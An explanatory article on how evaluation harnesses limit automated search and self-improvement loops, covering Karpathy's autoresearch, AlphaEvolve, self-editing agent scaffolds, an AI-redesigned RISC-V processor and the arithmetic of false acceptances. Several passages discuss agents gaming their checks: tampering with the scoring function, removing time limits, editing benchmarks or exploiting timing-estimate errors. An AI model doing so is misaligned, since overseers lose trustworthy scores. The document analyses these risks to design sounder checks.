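# How evaluation harnesses limit automated search and self-improvement loops

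## What an evaluation harness does in an automated search loop

An automated search loop improves something, such as a piece of software, a mathematical construction or a chip design, by trying many changes and keeping the ones that score better. The proposer suggests the changes. It may be a language model, an agent built around one, or a simple procedure that mutates code at random. The evaluation harness is the fixed code, data, tests and rules that score each proposal and determine whether the loop keeps it.

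Engineers ran such loops long before language models existed, using random variation or hand-written search rules to propose changes. A language model can propose a wider range of changes because it can read earlier results and write arbitrary code. The harness is still the loop's only source of information about whether a change was good, so qualities it does not measure have no influence on which changes are kept, and measurement errors carry over into the result.

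Interest in these loops has grown along with interest in recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems improving AI systems, including themselves. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found the same bottleneck in every branch of the work, the reliability of the signal that defines "better". Wen (2026), in a later survey with the same title, also counts feedback quality and independent validation among the central constraints, and adds that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

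### One turn of the loop

Suppose a team wants a faster function for sorting lists of numbers. Each turn starts from the incumbent, the best version kept so far. The proposer reads it, usually along with a record of earlier attempts, and suggests a change, such as a different method for short lists. With language models, the same agent normally suggests the change and writes the code for it, but the code can differ from the suggestion. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, describes an experiment by Trehan and Chopra in which models drifted toward a common, simpler solution when the proposed method proved hard to implement. The harness scores only the code, so a log entry such as "tried method X, no gain" may record the failure of a different method.

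The harness first runs the test that takes the least compute, a schema check that the proposal has the required form. The proposal may change only permitted files, and its function must take a list and return a list of the same length. Next comes the correctness gate, a pass-or-fail check that the proposal still does what it must do. Here the output has to be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. A function that returned only zeros would pass a test for order alone, and it would be extremely fast. In a loop that redesigns a processor, the equivalent gate has to establish that the new design still runs programs correctly, which takes far more work.

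Timing becomes meaningful only at this stage. The performance gate compares the proposal's measured score with the incumbent's and applies a rule for how much better it must be. If the proposal passes, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, the loop discards it and starts the next turn from the old version.

A harness's false acceptance rate is the share of proposals without real improvements that it keeps, and its true acceptance rate is the share of real improvements that it keeps. False acceptances get most of the attention, but a harness can also reject real improvements. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of a mistaken rejection from ordinary model testing. On a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better, but the test as written recorded a failure.

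### Autoresearch, a minimal example

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a loop with very few parts. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, sets a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). Three files matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads and prepares the training text and contains the function that computes the score. It stays as it is throughout.
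- `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The agent edits this file and no other, but it may change anything in it.
- `program.md` contains instructions to the agent in ordinary English. The human edits it.

Every experiment trains a model for five minutes of clock time, not counting startup and compilation. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. The fixed time also makes very different proposals comparable, since a larger model completes fewer training steps in five minutes and has to make up for them. Karpathy acknowledges that the loop finds the best model only for one machine and that time budget, and that results from different machines are not comparable.

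The score is validation bits per byte, written `val_bpb`. It measures how badly the trained model predicts text on which it did not train, and lower is better. The scoring function adds up the model's prediction loss over a fixed amount of validation text, in units called nats, and converts it:

bits per byte = total loss in nats ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes of text)

Dividing the loss by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. Suppose one model's tokens (word fragments) average 4 bytes and it has a loss of 2.80 nats per token, while another's average 5 bytes and it has a loss of 3.40. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte, 0.98 bits against 1.01, because each of its tokens covers more text.

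According to a reader's notes on the *karpathy/autoresearch* code, the agent edits the training file, runs it and reads the score. If the score has improved, the agent commits the change to version control and continues from there. If not, it resets the file to its previous state. After a crash, it tries a few repairs and then drops the idea.

Some invented scores show how this plays out. With the incumbent at 0.9979, a proposal that scores 0.9960 replaces it. The next proposal scores 0.9965. That would have beaten the original, but the bar has moved, so the agent reverts it. If s<sub>t</sub> is the score of experiment t, the best score on record is

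b<sub>t</sub> = min(b<sub>t−1</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>)

and this number can never rise. A chart of it slopes downward whether the kept changes are real improvements, lucky measurements or a mixture of the two. The slope alone is therefore weak evidence of progress.

This harness checks less than the one in the sorting example. It has the one-file rule instead of a schema check, and its correctness gate only requires the script to finish without crashing. Under the instruction file in a version of *autoresearch* adapted for Apple computers, the agent also weighs gains against complexity: an improvement of 0.001 that adds 20 lines of ugly code is probably not worth keeping, while the same improvement from deleting code is. The agent has to judge the ugliness of its own code because no function computes it.

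The separation between the files also depends on trusting the agent. *karpathy/autoresearch* points out that nothing in the code stops the agent from removing the time limit or tampering with the scoring function. The training script, which the agent is free to rewrite, enforces the time limit and calls the scorer. The same notes conclude that written instructions were enough for this setup with Claude as the agent, but this may not hold for other models or longer runs.

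*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, describes the project's progress chart, which shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements, or 18 percent. In one overnight session, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a little under 3 percent. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a longer run of 700 experiments over two days that yielded 20 improvements, or about 3 percent of experiments. The lower yield may mean that the incumbent had become harder to beat, although the two counts come from different runs and may not use the same standard for an improvement.

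Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that the training time this model needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is better evidence than the loop's own chart, because the larger model played no part in choosing the changes. It supports the 20 changes as a group, but one or several of them could still be worthless.

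Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of searching automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because they lacked a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. Both sides are partly right. The agent could have changed the whole architecture, but *karpathy/autoresearch* found that it mostly adjusted settings such as learning rates, which conventional tuning also covers. Kahn quotes Karpathy's larger claim that agents can optimize "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". A metric can be efficient to evaluate without capturing what its owner wants.

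### Keeping a population of programs

Autoresearch keeps only its current best version, so it immediately discards any change that makes results worse now but would have led to an improvement a few steps later. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, avoid this by keeping many programs at a time.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a pretrained language model with a systematic evaluator. One of its targets was the cap set problem, where the goal is to find the largest collection of points in n dimensions that contains no line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and three different points form a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. A collection with no line is called a cap set. In two dimensions there are nine points, and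 the largest cap set has four. The search becomes very hard in higher dimensions, but checking a proposed answer remains easy.

The language model writes a program that finds the points instead of listing them itself. According to *Materials science in the era of large language models*, FunSearch prompts the model to combine aspects of the best programs so far into a new one, and a small validation program then checks whether the resulting cap set is valid and how large it is. Validity is the correctness gate and size is the performance measure. Both are exact, so repeating the check gives the same answer. The check also deals with language models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, because a program built on a false idea yields an invalid or small set, however convincing the idea sounds.

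AlphaEvolve extends the method from single functions to larger bodies of code. As Weng describes it, the system stores a pool of candidate programs and builds a prompt from some of them, together with their results and instructions. A language model with fixed weights then generates edits. The system runs and scores each edited program and adds successful ones to the pool as possible parents of later programs. The agent can read the full code repository, but markers in the code show which regions it should improve. The results include faster code for matrix multiplication, better scheduling in data centers and simpler circuits for AI chips, and Google used them in its own AI infrastructure.

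Autoresearch uses the score only to decide whether to keep or revert a change. In a pool, the score also affects how often a program serves as a parent, so a program with an inflated score can influence many descendants before anyone notices. Pools can also fill up with near copies of one solution, so ShinkaEvolve, a later system that Weng discusses, uses a novelty check to reject candidates that are too similar to existing ones.

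### Agents that edit themselves, and two meanings of "harness"

In all of these loops, the agent works on something other than itself. Kahn makes this point about autoresearch, whose agent tunes a much smaller model. Self-editing agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, instead modify their own scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code around the model. They usually leave the model's weights unchanged.

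In Self-Harness, a 2026 system that Weng describes, the current agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause. The agent's underlying model then proposes narrow edits to the scaffold to address recurring failures. The system tests each edit on the tasks that supplied the failures and on a held-out set, and accepts it only if performance drops on neither. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the pass rate on held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, rose from 40.5 to 61.9 percent. If those held-out tasks were also used to select edits, as the description suggests, the second figure probably overstates the final agent's performance somewhat.

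A sound evaluation does not make up for a weak model proposing the changes. Weng describes an early experiment with the system STOP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the program that directs its attempts at improvement. Average performance on the downstream tasks rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

Writers use the word "harness", as in "Self-Harness", in different senses. Weng uses it for the entire system around a base model, including how it plans, calls tools, stores files and evaluates results. Chen and colleagues also use it for everything that turns a model into an agent, but they treat the evaluator as separate. Anthropic distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs tests from end to end and grades the outputs, from an agent harness, or scaffold, which enables a model to act as an agent. One researcher's complaint that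 explanations given at a machine-learning conference did not agree prompted a Hugging Face glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

The ambiguity can mislead because "the agent improved its own harness" could mean that the agent made useful engineering changes to its scaffold or that it changed the evaluation used to score it. Weng argues that the evaluator and the permission controls should probably sit outside any loop that edits the agent.

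### Ranking checks by reliability

Harnesses differ greatly in what they base their verdicts on. Chen and colleagues rank the possibilities in four levels, from most to least reliable.

Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, are the most reliable evaluators. They accept a result only if every step follows from stated rules, so a loop can run against one indefinitely without accepting a false result, provided that the formal statement expresses what people meant. Execution feedback, which comes from running the code, applying the tests and measuring the score, is the next most reliable. It is incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input.

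Learned judges, which are models that score work for which no mechanical test exists, rank below these. A judge's competence limits how reliable its scores are, and a proposer can learn to produce work that it favors. The survey cites an influential study of chatbot answers in which judges agreed with humans about 80 percent of the time. That may be adequate for comparing two chatbots, but a search loop is a harder setting because it can submit thousands of proposals and keeps the ones that score well, including those the judge overrates. The model's assessment of its own work, based on its confidence or the consistency of its answers, ranks lowest. It takes almost no resources to obtain and is the easiest to game.

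FunSearch and AlphaEvolve belong to the top two levels. One harness can also mix levels. Autoresearch uses execution feedback for its score but lets the agent weigh gain against complexity, so a reader has to find out which check decided a given change.

Chen and colleagues observe that demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking, with stronger gains in loops that have stronger checks. They call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". That caution is justified because the survey did not put the gains on a common scale. Strong checks also exist mainly in mathematics and programming, where attempts take few resources and language models are already good, so the subject matter may explain some of the pattern.

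The survey's Mirror Loop study isolates the effect better. Models from three providers criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent over the rounds, and the models ended up rewording what they already had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to bring new information back into the revisions. At the other end of the ranking, a sound reward did not keep training from failing. The survey reports work by Lin in which a model trained on programming tasks with a checkable pass-or-fail reward first improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to almost no correct answers.

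More reliable graders also cover fewer tasks, since few of the things people want from software or research have a proof checker. Anthropic describes the same trade-off among graders for agents: code-based graders are fast and reproducible but reject valid answers in an unexpected form, while model-based graders handle open-ended work but vary from run to run and need calibration against human experts. The ranking also leaves out whether the harness measures the right thing. For example, a timer can measure a sorting function to the microsecond on short lists when its users sort only long ones.

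## A complete harness, step by step: redesigning a small processor

In April 2026 a developer applied Karpathy's method to hardware. In the project, called auto-arch-tournament, coding agents redesigned a small processor and nearly doubled its speed on a standard benchmark in just under ten hours (AI Beat, 2026). *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of loop, credits the work to Bonetto, who posts online as fesens. Bonetto's harness combines most of the checks available to such a loop, from a restriction on files to formal proofs, but engineers who read about the project soon pointed out what those checks had missed.

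### The processor and its score

The processor follows RISC-V, an open specification of the instructions a processor must carry out and exactly what each one does. Bonetto started from a textbook design with a five-stage pipeline. This design worked on up to five instructions at a time, each at a different stage between fetching the instruction and storing its result, and finished them in program order. It had no cache or branch predictor and could start only one instruction per clock cycle. The design consists of text files in SystemVerilog, a language for describing circuits, so a language model can edit it much as it would edit a program.

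The target was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. Place-and-route software assigns each part of a design to a location on the chip and finds connections between the parts. It then estimates the highest safe clock frequency from the slowest path that a signal has to cover within one cycle. The workload was CoreMark, a small benchmark program for embedded processors that works through lists, multiplies matrices, runs a state machine and computes checksums. The score combines the two:

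iterations per second = clock frequency × CoreMark iterations per clock cycle

The original design ran 301 iterations per second at 135 MHz, or 2.23 per megahertz. The final one ran 577 at 199 MHz, or 2.90 per megahertz. The clock frequency rose by 47 percent and the work done per cycle by 30 percent, which together made the processor 1.92 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 60 percent of the gain came from the clock. The split matters because critics raised a different objection to each improvement.

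### From a written hypothesis to a new incumbent

Each round of the loop runs three slots in parallel. In each slot, one agent writes a hypothesis about the design, such as moving division out of the main arithmetic unit, and a second agent edits the circuit description to implement it. Each slot has its own working copy of the project, so a half-finished change in one cannot affect the others.

Before any editing, the schema check confirms that the hypothesis is in YAML, a structured text format, and has the required fields. A malformed hypothesis would otherwise use up a slot. Three slots over ten hours allow an average of about 25 minutes for each of the 73 hypotheses. Without this check, the final processor might well have been the same, but the loop would have tested fewer ideas and left a record that was harder to search.

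The implementing agent may edit the processor's source files but not the tests, the benchmark or the scoring code. Without this limit, an agent could raise the score by editing the scoring script or shortening the benchmark, and the incumbent could have ended up as the original processor with a false score. Bonetto's accounting sorts the 73 hypotheses into kept, slower, incorrect and too large for the chip. It has no category for attempts to edit a forbidden file, so readers can't tell from it whether any agent tried.

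The harness then runs 53 formal checks, which use mathematical search instead of sample inputs. They rely on YosysHQ's *RISC-V Formal Verification Framework*, which supplies a processor-independent specification of the instruction set and test setups for individual designs. The processor must have an extra port, called RVFI, that reports what each completed instruction did. A solver then looks for any sequence of instructions and inputs that would make those reports disagree with the specification.

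One change that the loop kept shows why this is useful. The agents added a predictor that assumes a branch to an earlier address, which usually marks the end of a program loop, will be taken. The processor starts fetching instructions from the top of the program loop before it knows whether the guess is right. When the program leaves the loop, the guess is wrong and the processor must discard those instructions. A design that failed to discard one of them in some rare combination of circumstances would still run most programs correctly. The solver covers all combinations, but only for a fixed number of clock cycles (engineers call such checks bounded), so it misses any fault that takes longer to develop.

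Co-simulation covers longer runs. The harness runs programs on a simulation of the new design and on a reference model, a separate implementation assumed to be correct, and compares their behavior. It also inserts random stalls on the bus that connects the processor to memory. These stalls help test another change that was kept, a slot that holds one pending write so that the pipeline does not have to wait for it. If memory always responded at once, the slot would be empty in time for the next write. With a stall, a second write can arrive while the first is still waiting, and a faulty design may lose one of them. Without stalls, the harness could have accepted a processor that worked in simulation but lost data with slower memory.

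Nine of the 73 hypotheses produced an incorrect processor. Another 60 were correct and fit the chip, and ten of these, or one in six, were faster than the incumbent. If the nine incorrect designs had the same chance of scoring faster and no other check stopped them, an average of 1.5 would have become the incumbent, and the probability of at least one doing so is 1 − (5/6)<sup>9</sup>, or 81 percent. Every later change would then have built on a broken processor. The true probability may be higher, because leaving out necessary work is an easy way to make a circuit faster.

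Designs that pass these checks go to place-and-route. Four did not fit on the chip, which a simulator would not have revealed because it can run a processor of any size. Without this step, the harness would also have had to score designs by cycle counts alone, and would have rejected one of the best changes. The original processor completed a division or remainder in a single cycle, so every cycle had to be long enough for the slowest operation. The agents moved division into a separate unit that takes several cycles, which lets the clock run faster. AI Beat reports that the change also halved the number of lookup tables (the small building blocks of an FPGA) in the design.

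The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A proposal might increase the work per cycle by 5 percent but add so much logic that the clock slows by 15 percent. A harness that counts only cycles would record a 5 percent gain, but the actual speed would fall from 301 to about 269 iterations per second (1.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.89).

Place-and-route starts from a random arrangement set by a number called a seed, so the same design can reach different clock frequencies with different seeds. The harness tries three seeds and uses the median. Suppose an unchanged design reaches 131, 135 and 142 MHz on three seeds. With one seed per design, the harness could measure the incumbent at 135 MHz and a proposal that does nothing useful at 142 MHz, and accept the proposal as a 5 percent gain. Using the median makes this mistake less likely, because two of the proposal's three seeds would have to give high frequencies,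 but three seeds are still a small sample.

The last correctness check is on the benchmark's results. CoreMark computes checksums of its results and reports whether the run succeeded, but it can report success when the results are wrong, so the harness compares the checksums again itself. This check covers a far longer run than the bounded proofs can, although only for one program. Without it, a processor that corrupted data late in the run could have received a score if the solver and the co-simulation had also missed the fault.

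The performance gate accepts any increase over the incumbent's score. Fifty hypotheses failed this gate because they made the processor slower. If the loop had merged those as well, and the effects had multiplied, an average slowdown of 1.3 percent per change would have cancelled the entire gain (0.987<sup>50</sup> × 1.92 ≈ 1). Most of the agents' plausible ideas about processor design were wrong for this processor, and measurement separated them from the ten that helped.

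### What the harness missed

The harness scored performance only by the processor's speed on CoreMark. A change that made CoreMark 1 percent faster and every other program 10 percent slower would have passed all the gates, since the other tests check only that programs run correctly. In an online discussion of the project, Bonetto agreed that the design is overfitted to CoreMark and said that trying other applications would have to wait until there was time.

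CoreMark is also a weak guide to how a small processor compares with a large one. According to WikiChip, its score per megahertz favors relatively simple designs, and a good simple core can appear to come within 20 percent of a complex one when the gap on real applications is much larger. This bias does not undermine a comparison between two simple cores, but it makes the score less useful to anyone choosing a processor.

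A startup's Frostbite processor, which AI agents also designed, shows how a holdout can measure overfitting. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that people chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that the design's lead in performance per watt over a conventional core falls from 4.59 times to 3.83 times on the other fifteen. Most of the advantage remained, at least in tests before manufacture. Bonetto's harness has no comparable holdout figure, so the size of its overfitting is unknown.

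The sharpest criticism in the discussion came from an engineer who had tried to build a RISC-V processor on FPGAs from the same manufacturer, Gowin. The engineer said that addition is exceptionally slow on those chips and that most of the improvements work around this. For instance, predicting a jump helps mainly because it avoids an addition, which would hardly matter on a better chip. A human designer would have struggled with the slow addition for a while, asked for help and switched to another chip. The loop could not make that switch because its harness fixed the chip in advance.

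Bonetto accepted the description of the chip but replied that the loop had also found improvements that do not depend on the chip. As evidence, Bonetto compared the new design with VexRiscv, a well-optimized, human-designed open-source RISC-V processor, which runs 370 iterations per second at 144 MHz on the same FPGA. The new design is 56 percent faster overall and 13 percent faster per megahertz. The second figure does not depend on how fast the chip can add, but it does depend on CoreMark, so it could reflect the overfitting that Bonetto had already conceded. Someone else in the discussion argued that exploiting a chip's quirks without human guidance was an achievement in itself. That is reasonable if the goal is a fast processor for this chip, but it does not support claims about processor design in general.

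The engineer had a more serious doubt about the clock frequency. In earlier work with the same place-and-route tool, designs that it rated above about 175 MHz had failed on a real board. The engineer suspected that the tool's timing estimates were off and that the agents were optimizing toward the error. This experience was more than a year old and involved a related board, and the engineer invited corrections. If the limit applies, the final processor would reach about 507 iterations per second (2.90 × 175). Its gain over the original would shrink from 92 to 69 percent, and its lead over VexRiscv from 56 to 37 percent. The loop would still have produced a faster processor, but some of its last steps would have raised the estimated speed without raising the speed on real hardware.

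The same engineer thought that almost all the gains in clock frequency looked like place-and-route noise, apart from the division change, and that one of the predictors also looked like a real improvement. Noise could plausibly explain individual steps, because the harness accepts any increase and uses only three seeds, but it is a poor explanation for the whole rise from 135 to 199 MHz. If the harness compares each proposal with the incumbent's recorded score, the proposal has to beat a score that already includes any earlier luck, so lucky measurements do not add up from one kept change to the next. Most likely, a few large improvements account for most of the rise, and some of the smaller changes gave no real benefit.

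One kept change may not have improved the processor, a possibility the engineer did not mention. AI Beat lists a "segmented RVFI performance counter" among the improvements. RVFI is the reporting port that the formal checks require, and a finished product has no use for it. If place-and-route included the port, then the port was slowing the processor down, and the agents recovered some of that speed without improving the processor anyone would use. If place-and-route left the port out, the change should not have affected the clock, and the gain was probably noise. Running place-and-route on a version without the port would show which explanation is right.

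Bonetto told the engineer that a board was due to arrive the following week. A test on the board would need to run the original and final processors at increasing clock frequencies until each failed, then compare those limits with the tool's estimates.

### The same harness with different models

In a post about the project, Bonetto concluded that the loop is a commodity anyone can assemble from a model, a prompt and a scoreboard, but only people who know the domain can write the verifier, which defines what "correct" means there. If they leave rules out, the agent will satisfy whatever rules it infers from what it can observe, and nobody will notice until the product is in use. Bonetto predicts that the companies with the best verifier will win, rather than those with the smartest planner.

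Bonetto's other experiment complicates that last claim. It kept the harness fixed and changed the model that proposes and implements the designs. Bonetto, writing as fesens, published the results in *HWE Bench*, which shares its name with an unrelated benchmark for repairing bugs in hardware code. Every run starts from the same baseline processor and lasts 15 rounds with three slots each. The table lists each model's best score, its mean over all runs, and the clock frequency of its best design. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, and the final one applies the engineer's suspected limit of 175 MHz.

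| Model and reasoning effort | Completed runs | Best score | Mean score | Clock (MHz) | Score per MHz | Best score if capped at 175 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 3 | 525 | 468.3 | 220 | 2.39 | 418 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 2 | 514 | 505.0 | 203 | 2.53 | 443 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 3 | 462 | 430.2 | 187 | 2.47 | 432 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 3 | 432 | 423.5 | 201 | 2.15 | 376 |
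| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 396 | 339.5 | 166 | 2.39 | 396 |
| VexRiscv (human design) | – | 370 | – | 144 | 2.57 | 370 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 355 | 339.4 | 150 | 2.36 | 355 |
| Baseline processor | – | 283 | – | 127 | 2.23 | 283 |

With identical gates, the best scores range from 355 to 525, or 25 to 86 percent above the baseline. The gap is too wide to be explained by variation between runs. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort varied the most, with a standard deviation of 53, yet its mean is still well over 100 points above Gemini's. As in the STOP experiment, the result depended on the model as well as the evaluation, because some models had better ideas or implemented them better.

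The order near the top is much less certain. GPT-5.5 has the best score, but GPT-5.4 has the best mean, and two or three runs are too few to choose between them. The three rows for GPT-5.5 suggest that more reasoning helps, although the means for medium and high effort differ by only 7 points. Kimi's row contains an error or mixes different sets of runs. Its mean exactly matches one run at 396 and another that never improved on the baseline, but two such runs could not have the standard deviation of 8.3 that fesens lists.

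The baseline row suggests how much the clock estimate can vary. The starting processor scored 301 at 135 MHz in the original project and 283 at 127 MHz here. Both scores equal 2.23 per megahertz, so the two versions probably do the same work in each cycle, and the 6 percent difference comes from the clock estimate. Bonetto may have changed the tool's settings or details of the circuit between the two experiments. Even so, the difference is almost as large as the average gain from a kept change in the original run, which was 6.7 percent (1.067<sup>10</sup> is 1.92). For the same reason, it is unsafe to compare scores across the two experiments.

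Five of the models' best designs beat VexRiscv, but all five score lower per megahertz. They do less work per cycle and win only because place-and-route gives them a faster clock. GPT-5.5's design at medium effort fell below even the baseline in score per megahertz. Bonetto defends the original design on the grounds that it outperforms VexRiscv at equal clock frequency, but that defense does not apply to these five.

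*HWE Bench* calculates its score by multiplying a processor's estimated clock frequency by its work per cycle. It describes the score as the processor's actual speed on a real FPGA, but reports no measurements from a board. With clock frequency limited to 175 MHz, all five designs would still beat VexRiscv, but GPT-5.5 at its highest effort would drop from first place to third. If the harness had included this limit, the agents would presumably have put more effort into increasing work per cycle once a faster clock no longer raised the score.

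## Estimating how many kept changes are real

Bonetto's loop kept ten of its 73 proposed changes to the processor, and an engineer who read about the project suspected that some of the ten were noise. The loop's log cannot confirm or rule this out, because every kept change raised the score. But three numbers are enough to estimate how many of a loop's kept changes are real: the share of proposals that are real improvements (p), the true acceptance rate (T) and the false acceptance rate (F).

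### The formula

Suppose a proposer makes 1,000 proposals and 2 percent of them, or 20, are real improvements. The harness keeps 90 percent of the real improvements and 5 percent of everything else. It therefore keeps 18 of the 20 real improvements, along with 49 of the other 980 proposals. Only 18 of the 67 kept changes are real, or 27 percent. In general:

share of kept changes that are real = pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F)

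Bad proposals outnumber good ones by 49 to 1 here, so a gate that rejects 95 percent of bad proposals still lets through more bad changes than good ones. If F falls to 0.5 percent, the harness keeps 18 real improvements and about 5 false ones, which raises the share of kept changes that are real from 27 to 79 percent. Raising T to 100 percent instead would lift that share only to 29 percent.

For the same reason, a single accuracy figure can mislead. One standard measure, Youden's index, is T − F, which is zero when the gate does no better than keeping proposals at random. In the example, cutting F from 5 to 0.5 percent nearly triples the share of real changes but raises the index only from 0.85 to 0.895. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses the index in a formula for how far a simple accept-if-approved rule falls short of the best possible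 result. The formula also includes the overall acceptance rate, which falls from 6.7 to 2.3 percent in the example and accounts for most of the difference.

The formula does not include the number of proposals. A longer run keeps more changes, but the expected share that are real stays the same as long as p, T and F do. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) established an early version of this limit for models that write a program repeatedly until one passes a set of tests. Some of the programs that pass are wrong, and further attempts do not make a passing program any more likely to be right. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy with any amount of computing. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o on HumanEval,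 a set of short programming tasks.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls the same expression a precision ceiling. The gap between finding an answer and recognizing it can be large. Given enough attempts, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer for 98 percent of 128 math problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43 percent of the time.

The formula can also be used to check published results. Karpathy's longer autoresearch run kept 20 of 700 changes. With an F of 5 percent, the loop would have kept about 35 worthless changes, more than it kept in total, so its F was almost certainly lower. With an F of 1 percent, about 7 of the 20 would be false, and with 2 percent, about 14. The published counts are compatible with either rate.

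### When keeping changes does more harm than good

A false keep may cost nothing except some extra code, or it may damage something the score does not measure. Suppose that each one costs as much as a real improvement gains. An average proposal then brings a gain of pT and a loss of (1 − p)F, so the loop loses ground once

F > pT ÷ (1 − p)

With p at 2 percent and T at 90 percent, the limit on F is 0.018 ÷ 0.98, or 1.8 percent. A gate with an F of 5 percent gains 18 units per 1,000 proposals and loses 49, while its progress chart shows 67 improvements. The limit rises to 18 percent if a false keep loses only a tenth of what a real improvement gains, and falls to 0.18 percent if it loses ten times that gain.

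Early in a search, some improvements are usually easy to find. As these run out, p falls, and a gate that once produced a net gain can start to do harm. The table assumes a T of 90 percent and equal losses and gains.

| Proposals that are real improvements (p) | Break-even F | Kept changes that are real if F is 5% | Kept changes that are real if F is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 49% | 90% |
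| 2% | 1.8% | 27% | 79% |
| 1% | 0.91% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.5% | 0.45% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 3% | 27% |

The gate with an F of 0.5 percent works well at first but does net harm once fewer than about 1 in 180 proposals is a real improvement. Someone running the loop should therefore tighten the gate or stop as real improvements become rarer.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar decline on math problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, then asked human experts to check a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28 percent wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35 percent where it had needed three or four, and 49 percent where it had needed five to eight. Two language models judged the same answers and found only 24 and 13 percent wrong in the last group.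 The study compares easy problems with hard ones, not early and late stages of one loop. F may also be higher on hard problems, but in either case a success that took many attempts deserves more suspicion.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how many attempts are best when wrong programs that pass the tests are penalized. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even when computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

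A self-improvement loop can leave a system worse off than making no changes. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes agents that repair their own scaffold (the "harness" of the title) in a pipeline that flags cases in credit work. False alarms were visible to the loop, but missed cases mostly were not, so a change that flagged fewer cases looked like a repair. Without an acceptance gate, the loop admitted 309 changes that increased the true error rate, and it ended with more than 10 percent of cases missed in 49 of 90 runs. In one setting, it made 940 excess errors while adapting, compared with 780 had the faulty pipeline been left unchanged. With the gate, the loop accepted 144 changes from the same proposers, and none was false. This is a strong result, although zero out of 144 is still statistically compatible with a false share of about 2 percent.

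### When a second check helps

One way to keep fewer false improvements is to add a second gate. Suppose a proposal has to pass two gates, each with a T of 90 percent and an F of 5 percent, and their errors are independent. Together they have a T of 81 percent and an F of 0.25 percent. Out of 1,000 proposals, they keep about 16 real improvements and 2.5 false ones, so 87 percent of the kept changes are real. The second gate also rejects about two real improvements that the first would have kept.

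If both gates accept and reject the same proposals, the second one removes nothing. The share of kept changes that are real stays at 27 percent, and the loop runs two checks instead of one. Two test suites that the same model wrote from the same description may agree almost this closely. If half of the bad proposals that pass one gate also pass the other, the share rises to only 40 percent. The share drops to 25 percent if the second gate passes all the same bad proposals but independently rejects a tenth of the real improvements.

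An added check raises the share only if it cuts false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar proves a matching condition for repeating one noisy check k times and going by the majority verdict. If T<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>1</sub> are the rates for a single check and T<sub>k</sub> and F<sub>k</sub> those for the majority, repetition lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

F<sub>k</sub> ÷ F<sub>1</sub> > T<sub>k</sub> ÷ T<sub>1</sub>

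An example from the paper shows how repeating a check can make the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose 40 percent of answers are right, and a judge always accepts nine-tenths of these and never accepts the rest. Among the wrong answers, 60 percent are persuasive and pass a single check 75 percent of the time, while the others pass 5 percent of the time. A single check then accepts 47 percent of wrong answers. With many checks, a majority vote accepts all the persuasive wrong answers and none of the others, so F rises to 60 percent. T stays at 90 percent, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56 to 50 percent.

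Suppose instead that every right answer has a 60 percent chance of passing a single check. Majority voting then raises T from 60 to 100 percent. The share of right answers rises from 46 to 53 percent, even though F increases just as before.

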